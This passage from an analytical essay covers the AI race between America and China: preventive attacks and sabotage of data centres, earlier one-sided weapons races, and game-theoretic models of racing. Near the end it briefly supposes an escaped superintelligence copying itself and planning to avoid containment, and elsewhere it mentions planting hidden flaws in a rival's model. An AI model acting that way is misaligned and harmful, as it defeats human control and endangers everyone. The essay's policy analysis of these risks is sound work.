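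The laggard gains from any delay, so sabotage can help it without winning a war. In the example, each extra year at the old balance of power is worth about 0.4 to the laggard, the difference between a 50% and a 10% chance of winning. The table compares three attacks using invented odds, and again treats nuclear war as a loss of 20.

| Attack | Expected delay | Gain from delay | Chance of nuclear war | Expected loss | Net result |
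|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 3 months | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.02 | +0.08 |
| Covert damage to cables and power | 6 months | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Missile strike on data centres | 2 years | 0.80 | 10% | 2.00 | −1.20 |

The missile strike fails this test badly, and covert sabotage passes it only narrowly. If sabotage carried a 2% chance of nuclear war instead of 0.5%, its expected loss would be 0.40, twice the gain. No government can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell 2% from 0.5%.

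Deniability makes sabotage more attractive, because it is hard to deter attackers with threats of punishment if nobody can identify them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that a large missile strike would be obvious, but the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination may never learn who was responsible.

### How likely is a preventive war?

The most direct study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025). They develop a framework of variables, apply it to three scenarios, and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches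 the same conclusion.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out the study's four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available attacks would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The worked example covers the first three but assumes the fourth, because its leader always exploits its advantage. Suppose the laggard thought there was a 50% chance that the leader would keep to an equal split. Peace would then be worth up to 3.7, and attacking would be the better choice only if the losses from war were below 1.3. A government that considers its rival unpredictable has much less reason to attack than one that is certain of ruin.

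According to Anthropic co-founder Clark, the RAND researchers think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect fast change and a lasting reward for being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

Clark sees an uncomfortable choice for people who advise governments, because warning leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare but could also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk.

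A RAND exercise about the arrival of AGI offers some support for this worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences. Still, officials would normally question weak intelligence during the usual procedures.

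### Why the leader might attack first

The finding about monopolies implies that some of the danger of attack comes from the leader instead of the laggard. If the example is reversed, the leader already has AGI and a 90% chance of winning a war, but expects only an even chance once its rival has AGI too. War now would be worth 9 minus the leader's losses from fighting. Peace would be worth at most 5.5, so the leader would accept losses of up to 3.5.

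That is only slightly more than the 3.1 the laggard would accept, so the losses from fighting probably matter more. A state with the only AGI would be stronger than its opponent, perhaps with new weapons and better intelligence, and would know from experience what AGI can do. A laggard trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast.

The risk of attack also complicates the advice to race. A state that is behind could be attacked just before it catches up, so it would have a reason to hide its progress. That secrecy could alarm the leader further.

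American analysts already discuss strikes on Chinese data centres. In his report on AGI and the two superpowers, Jacob Stokes wrote that Washington should consider them, even before China had AGI, if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching it first. He said officials would have to weigh the risk of escalation. Burdette and Demelash would class this as an attack to prevent a monopoly, the less likely kind. But there is a precedent for attacking data centres, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

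### Why some researchers expect a much higher risk of war

Katzke and Futerman consider great-power war one of the gravest dangers of a race to superintelligence. They argue that a state can avoid a significant risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it can keep its project secret, or if its rivals think they can win. The case for racing already assumes that governments understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. The only condition left is that rivals think they can win, which means a close race in which neither side can count on victory.

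A one-sided race removes that last safeguard, because the laggard knows it is losing and, by holding back, has given up its best hope of catching up. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a laggard that starts to race has less need to attack.

Their conclusion conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's less than it seems to, because the two pairs ask different questions. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, then ask what would follow. Burdette and Demelash treat it as uncertain whether leaders will come to believe this. Both pairs could accept, for example, a 10% chance that leaders come to believe it and a 20% chance of an attack if they do, which would make the overall chance 2%.

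The low overall estimate is more useful for judging the danger today, when Chinese leaders show few public signs of expecting a disarming strike. It would quickly be outdated if they began to expect one.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post on the proposal, quotes a passage saying that some leaders may turn to physical attacks on data centres if milder measures fail, though such attacks are "likely unnecessary". In dire circumstances, states might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

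Delaney separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it. The recommendation is that governments should make the arrangement more stable, so that America and China improve their AI slowly and safely together. Someone could accept the prediction and still consider the result a disaster.

Delaney also estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three will happen.

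The same figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out such sabotage, and about a 17% chance that it does so and America refuses to back down. That second outcome need not mean war, since America might keep building in better-protected places. But even then, a proposal meant to keep the peace would have led to a direct confrontation between nuclear powers.

### Knowing when to act

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

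Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and that a spy agency raises the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the danger is real is only about 32%, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

The leader could make detection even harder by moving in small steps. Delaney imagines America adding chips and enlarging its training runs so gradually that no single step provokes a response. The share of research that AI does can also rise little by little, so self-improving AI is a less clear red line than it seems.

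Delaney presents the other side, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. He notes that a threat can work without a clear red line. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that uncertainty makes Russia more careful. A state could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits are before anyone used missiles.

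This answers the complaint about red lines better than the one about intelligence. NATO can see an aircraft on radar, but a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. China would probably notice a huge new data centre but might miss a discovery that made the existing ones ten times as useful.

Timing is another difficulty. Delaney thinks China would be caught by surprise if progress were too fast, and America might never gain a decisive advantage if it were too slow. He expects that progress over months to years would leave China enough time to respond. But if the leader needed nine months to turn fully automated AI research into an unchallengeable advantage, a laggard that took four months to notice and six more to decide and prepare would be a month too late.

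Mazarr adds that a state might deliberately rush through the period when it is vulnerable to attack. If it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could use its new abilities to block the attack, so the threat of sabotage might encourage it to speed up.

Mazarr thinks such a sprint is unlikely to succeed, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no single moment would offer total dominance, and an attack would prevent little. This is the most reassuring answer to the fear of preventive war, but it depends on the speed of progress. METR's findings at Anthropic make a long, gradual transition a less safe assumption, though they don't refute his argument.

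### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr's bluntest objection is that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the threat to attack those targets isn't believable.

Delaney answers in a review that computing power is currently concentrated in relatively few places, and that a saboteur doesn't need to destroy all of it. Delaney adds that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to trust the model with the military tasks that a decisive advantage would depend on.

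However, delaying a project is easier than erasing a lead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' figures, America has five times as much computing performance as China, so China would have to disable four-fifths of America's to draw level. If America then disabled four-fifths of China's, it would regain its fivefold lead, and both countries would be poorer and develop AI more slowly.

The attacker would also leave much of the leader's knowledge intact. American researchers would remember which methods worked, and copies of their models could survive elsewhere. Training could move underground or spread across many smaller sites. Delaney replies that this would take a great deal of time and money, and that China might catch up in the meantime. Sabotage therefore looks more useful for delaying the leader by months than for settling the contest, and a delay of that length helps a state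 most when it is already close behind.

Many of the critics want to make attacks on AI even less effective. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centres out, strengthening them and building spare capacity, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first.

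Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should build data centres far from towns and military bases, and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what was happening and stop it with a cyberattack that killed nobody. If America blocked nonviolent options like this, a frightened China would have only violent ones left.

Protecting data centres could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. If America announced that its data centres would be safe from sabotage in two years, China would expect its ability to interfere to shrink quickly, and this kind of shift causes wars in Powell's model. It would be safest for America to build the protection early, before China saw America's lead as a threat to its survival.

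### Whether sabotage would stay limited

In Mazarr's view, mutual assured destruction kept the nuclear peace because neither side could gain by striking first. But MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr and his colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Powell's model supports part of this warning. If each state is more likely to win when it attacks first, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose striking first would raise either side's chance of victory from 40% to 60%. War could then break out between patient states if fighting would destroy less than about 17% of what was at stake. A secret flaw planted in a rival's computers might create this kind of pressure to strike first, because the flaw would become useless once the rival found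 it.

China has strong reasons to be cautious about attacking. Delaney notes that AI facilities are closely tied to America's economy and armed forces, so an attack on them might look like the start of a wider war. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts, and physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. Cyberattacks are already common, which is one reason to expect sabotage to begin with them. But if the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem much less extraordinary.

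America might also misread a limited attack or a warning. China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so America could mistake a real threat for a bluff. Delaney thinks most Americans would rather negotiate than risk a nuclear war for dominance, but giving in to sabotage could look weak, and politicians who favoured escalation might prevail.

An American president would find it easier to back down if China offered something in return. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. China would have little chance of getting a slowdown if it sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own.

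Shared dangers could help as well. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games. When he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Sabotage might therefore be more useful to the lagging state for opening negotiations than for winning, provided that the leader knows who carried it out and what would make it stop. The deniability that makes sabotage less risky for the attacker would then hinder negotiations.

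## What earlier one-sided weapons races show

States have raced for powerful weapons before without a serious competitor. During the Second World War, American and British scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb while Germany barely tried. America then had the world's only atomic bombs for four years. From the 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly built up biological weapons, which America had given up. The weapon itself did not end the main rival's independence in any of these cases, but the reasons differ, and only some of them would apply to AI.

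### The race against a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugees from the Nazis, such as Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared what Hitler might do with it. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America would have any. He had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and might have started sooner.

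That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), armaments minister Albert Speer and the project's physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Its physicists continued small-scale reactor research, so the race became one-sided just as America was speeding up.

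The Allies took more than two years to be sure of this. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that America couldn't treat that conclusion as final while any doubt remained. By June, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense.

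The best evidence about Germany's atomic program came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. Alsos, a team of investigators who followed the Allied armies, captured documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who called the documents irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

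The American project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in December 1944 because he no longer saw a reason for his work. In his *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Rotblat had heard Groves say in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The CERN Courier notes that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

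The German scientists didn't know they were losing. Bernstein and Cassidy recount in *Physics Today* that the news from Hiroshima shook those the Allies had interned, because they had thought they were far ahead. Germany therefore had no reason to speed up, attack the American project or seek a deal over it.

Conventional armies defeated Germany in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. America instead used it against Japan, which had no serious atomic programme and surrendered within a week of the second bomb. Japan was already losing badly and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, so historians still argue about how much the bomb contributed. Still, Japan is the closest of these examples to the fear behind the racing argument, because it had no comparable weapon and no way to retaliate.

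The Bulletin's article defends the scientists' decision to sprint in 1942, given what they knew. That seems fair, since even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly could justify a project that cost 0.4% of America's economic output in 1944. After November 1944 the German threat could no longer justify the project, but by then the project had its own momentum. The sprint also produced secrets that the Soviet Union stole.

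### How the Soviet Union caught up

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for about 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Stalin committed his country fully to building a bomb after Hiroshima, but he doesn't seem to have panicked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he showed little fear of the bomb's destructive power and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. The side that is behind may therefore race hard without believing that its survival is in immediate danger.

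Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union important information. America also published some in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to limit what people could reveal, and he wrongly believed the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Even with this help, one historian estimates that the Soviet project cost more than the American one, so copying may have saved time but not money.

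The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but most officials came to expect a much longer lead. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds that American intelligence put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953. America had dismantled much of its wartime atomic intelligence service, and analysts filled the gaps with guesses. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and in 1948 he likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

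### The failure of the Baruch Plan

America did offer a deal. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the raw materials for atomic energy and run every atomic activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state gained too much if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid it.

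The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to let its resources be surveyed at the start, while America would have given up its bombs only at the end and could have kept making them in the meantime. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that America wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining chips, its uranium and the state of its research, before America decided whether to continue. Inspections could also have given American bombers a list of targets.

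The Soviet counterproposal put the risk on America by requiring it to destroy its bombs within three months. Each country would then have punished violations under its own laws. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure America would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The two countries faced a commitment problem, because whichever took the first large step would have had to trust the other to do its part later.

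### Why America did not attack

Some Americans, including General Curtis LeMay, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that America threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Even the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, wanted America to threaten war.

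In 1947 an official review of atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, recommended that America be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant passages for President Truman and, according to Gentile (2000) in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, did not try to discredit them. Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

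He also lacked the means to win one quickly. America had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, almost 60% of the way through its nuclear monopoly, and 50 in 1948. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, examined an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The 1947 stockpile would have supplied fewer than one bomb for every five of those cities. The study estimated that the full attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

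American planners also knew too little about where the Soviet atomic facilities were. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions and could have occupied much of Western Europe in response to an American attack. The American public was tired of war, and many officials hoped to contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid.

Complacency also helped keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years saw no need to hurry, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. The case fits Powell's warning that better information can bring a preventive war sooner.

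The calls for war grew louder after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly supported "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post for recommending a preventive attack. Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans kept discussing the idea even after Truman silenced his officials.

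Just after the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, it had only a few bombs, while America had more than 100. The Soviet Union may therefore have been in more danger then than during most of America's nuclear monopoly. A side that catches up with its rival's technology still needs time to build an arsenal that can survive an attack.

A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong discussion, guesses that America held back because killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable without a claim of self-defence. On this view, whether a lead is decisive depends partly on the leader's values. That may reassure a laggard that knows the leading country's values, but the laggard can't be sure that a future government there will share them.

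### How little the monopoly achieved

The bomb was not much use for coercion. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, took a hard line at first but turned to cooperation in late 1945, after realising that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviet Union. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe while America alone had atomic weapons. In June 1948 he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and America and its allies responded with an airlift that lasted more than a year.

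America's nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, though it is hard to show that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. He could discount threats to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Poland or road access to Berlin, because carrying them out would have done America far more harm than losing either dispute.

America responded to the loss of its nuclear monopoly by racing harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes the Soviet test as part of the background to NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for a large military build-up. America tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later.

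America's early nuclear lead gave way to a danger it shared with the Soviet Union. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of becoming a nuclear war. America's sprint to build the bomb probably brought on that danger sooner, though the Soviet Union might have built one even if America had not.

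### The hidden race in biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of America's stocks. The weapons were unpredictable, and America's nuclear arsenal already deterred attacks. Giving them up also made it easier to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 America, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

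The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

Soviet officials may have thought that America was racing too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that America was hiding a biological weapons programme. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites and found no sign of one. For about 20 years, the Soviet Union had been competing with a programme that did not exist, much as the Manhattan Project's scientists had.

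The Soviet programme stayed hidden because it looked like ordinary medical research. A factory that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and the convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Britain and America learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

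America did not race, attack or demand a new deal in response, because for most of the period it didn't know what it was facing. Even so, its survival was not in obvious danger. A Soviet biological attack could have killed enormous numbers of people, but America could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also couldn't use the programme to make threats without admitting that it had broken the convention. The Soviet Union still had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history when it collapsed in 1991.

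This is only partly reassuring. America's ignorance of the Soviet programme did little harm because its nuclear deterrent did not depend on that knowledge. If the Soviet Union had been secretly developing a way to disable that deterrent, the same ignorance could have been fatal.

### Mistaken beliefs and the limits of destruction

Governments have misjudged their rivals' weapons programmes. America overestimated Germany's atomic programme and underestimated the Soviet Union's. In the late 1950s, American officials wrongly feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and hurried to build intercontinental missiles. The Bulletin's article cites a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while America had about 40.

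Groves's reply to the British shows the limits of better intelligence as a remedy. When spies report that they have found no weapons programme, a frightened government can always answer that they might have missed it. AI adds the opposite problem of faked progress. The Bulletin's article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so push its rivals into spending heavily on abilities that may be impossible to achieve.

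The cases also suggest that a country can survive being several years behind if the weapon mainly destroys things. A country that led in atomic or biological weapons could have killed a rival's people, but it would still have needed soldiers and local collaborators to run the rival's ministries, police its streets and persuade its citizens to obey. AI might do some of that work, for example by monitoring a population or replacing officials who refused to cooperate, so a lead in AI could be easier to turn into control.

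This history is a poor basis for a forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early nuclear period as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. For example, Truman might have had better intelligence about the Soviet bomb, or a different president might have been less opposed to preventive war.

### Why AI may be different

The Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States in building an atomic bomb and three years behind in building a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb couldn't help American scientists design a better one, whereas AI can speed up AI research. If this feedback is strong enough, a lead of a few months in AI could have much larger effects than those nuclear leads did.

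Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second-strike capability, but they see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. An AI capability that protects a state that is behind might no longer protect it a year later.

AI may take much longer to show its effects than the atomic bomb did. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts the immediate shock of Hiroshima with technologies such as electricity, which countries took decades to absorb. Slow effects would give a laggard time to respond if it noticed that it was behind. But air sampling will not detect the first superintelligence as it detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with that evidence, some officials refused to believe that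 the American monopoly was over.

Companies do most of the work on AI, while governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. This could help a laggard, because companies publish research and sell their products abroad. It also makes restraint harder. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which had no civilian customers and which his generals hardly needed, but a government that halted its AI companies would lose growth and tax revenue as well as military power. As with Soviet vaccine factories, inspectors might also struggle to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training a weapon.

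The last difference is that AI might act against the people who built it. Katzke and Futerman emphasise that nuclear weapons need human operators, whereas a superintelligence could act on its own. Pathogens are the closest parallel among earlier weapons. At Sverdlovsk, the anthrax killed the Soviet Union's own citizens and did not reach its rival. But the spores could not spread from one victim to the next or plan to avoid containment. An escaped superintelligence might copy itself and make such plans, which would endanger the laggard even if the leader had never meant to threaten it.

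## Whether racing is the best reply to a rival that races

Under premise 5, a state that fears a racing rival must race, attack or reach a deal. Whether racing is the best of these is easiest to judge when the two states are equal, because neither has a head start that could make racing hopeless or unnecessary. Some models, such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), let one state start ahead.

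### One winner and a shared danger

Abraham and colleagues model two states that each choose, once and at the same time, whether to develop AI cautiously or to race. Exactly one state reaches AGI first, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance. Four numbers determine what a state can expect:

- A is the payoff for coming first.
- B is the payoff for coming second.
- x is the chance that a cautious state beats a racing one, which is less than one half.
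- c is the cost to each state of the dangers that racing creates, such as loss of control or war.

Both states bear c as soon as either of them races, whichever one wins.

Suppose the rival is cautious. A state that is cautious too can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, while one that races can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Racing therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is how much racing improves the state's odds, multiplied by how much better first place is than second.

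If the rival races, the state bears the shared danger, c, whether or not it races too, so c doesn't affect its choice. The state gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing, which is positive if first place is better than second. In this model, racing is therefore the best reply to a rival that races, however large the shared danger is.

The table shows one state's payoffs when A = 100, x = 0.25 and c = 30, for two values of B.

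| Situation | B = 20 | B = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 60 | 0 |
| Both race | 30 | −30 |
| This state races alone | 50 | 20 |
| The rival races alone | 10 | −80 |

When B is 20, a lone racer has a 75% chance of getting 100 and a 25% chance of getting 20, for an expected payoff of 80, or 50 after subtracting the shared loss of 30. It would get 60 if both states were cautious, so this is a coordination game. Neither state gains by racing while the other is cautious, but if one races, the other should too.

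### When second place means losing independence

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive because the second state can adopt AGI once it exists. This leaves out the fear behind the argument for racing, which is that the loser would also lose its independence. Setting B at −100 extends their model to that case.

The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Against a cautious rival, for example, a state gets 20 by racing and 0 by staying cautious. Both states therefore race and end up with −30, although both would have been better off if both had been cautious.

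Second place doesn't have to be nearly that bad for racing to become the better reply to a cautious rival. With the other numbers unchanged, B only has to fall below −20. Calling second place existential is a claim about B, and that claim can undo otherwise stable cooperation even if the technology hasn't changed.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on the payoffs. If only one government believes that B is −100, it will race regardless. The other may still believe that B is 20, but its best reply to a rival that races is to race too, so both end up racing.

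A greater shared danger has the opposite effect. If c rose above 50 in the example with B at −100, neither state would want to race against a cautious rival, so shared caution would be stable again.

### When states can respond to each other

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game with the payoffs in the table. Until then, both states earn something from ordinary AI and choose again each round. They might agree to stay cautious as long as neither races, and to race in every later round if either does. The threat is believable because racing is each state's best reply to a rival that races.

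Suppose B is −100 and ordinary AI yields the same payoff whatever the states do. A state that breaks the agreement gets 20 if AGI arrives that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the rival responds, both race, and each has an expected payoff of −30. Caution is worth 0, so breaking the agreement is better than caution only if AGI has more than a 60% chance of arriving before the rival responds.

States are more likely to escape the prisoner's dilemma if AGI is some way off and they can detect cheating quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that fast detection could leave the first state to break an agreement with little better than an even chance of winning. Cooperation is also easier if carefully developed AI earns more than rushed AI before AGI arrives, perhaps because customers trust it more. Explosive AI progress would make cooperation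 harder, since a single round could then decide the race.

### The "suicide region"

The shared danger also drops out of a model by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The race is already under way in this model, and the question is when a state would deploy AGI. The payoffs are:

- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it stays under control, and S is the share of its value that goes to the second state. D is each state's loss from ruin, and I is what the first state spends on deployment. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between first and second place.

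Suppose the winner takes everything, V is 40, π is 80%, D is 200 and I is 10. Deploying first is then worth −18 and deploying second is worth −40. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore go first, although it would be better off if nobody deployed. If D, the harm from ruin, doubles, the payoffs fall to −58 and −80, but going first is still better by 22.

Tan calls the range in which states behave like this the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from an AGI value of 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper limit to 112.5, so a greater danger makes more of these deployments reckless without preventing any. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

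The pressure to race grows if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If the state in the example believes that its rival has only a 70% chance of keeping control, coming second is worth −60 to it instead of −40. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". It increases with how bad ruin would be, so the government most afraid of losing control could also be the keenest to race, if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

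Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make ruin look worse. In the RAND model, such a disaster might help by pushing c above 50. The models differ because Abraham and colleagues let each state choose whether a race begins, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. His model is therefore a good guide for a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but it doesn't show that the rival will deploy.

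One of Tan's two proposed remedies is private liability, under which a developer would hand collateral to an independent custodian before deploying AGI and lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. The developer has to pay in advance because no court could collect the money after human extinction. Tan sets the ideal penalty at twice one state's loss from ruin, so that the developer considers its rival's loss as well as its own. He admits that nobody could post that much, but argues that smaller sums would still discourage unsafe deployment. Liability seems better suited to companies than to superpowers, since no authority could easily seize a superpower's money.

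The other remedy is to share the prize. An equal split would remove any reason to go first. In the example, the second state would need about 44% of AGI's value to make its rival wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together. Sharing directly reduces the fear of coming second, much as raising B does in the RAND model. But a promise to share faces the commitment problem of premise 4, because a state that wins everything may decide to keep it.

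### When a second racer adds to the danger

The RAND model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger created by the first. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their results. With the numbers in the table, a state gains 20 by matching a racer when B is 20, or 50 when B is −100. Caution is the better reply only if a second racer would increase c by more than this gain.

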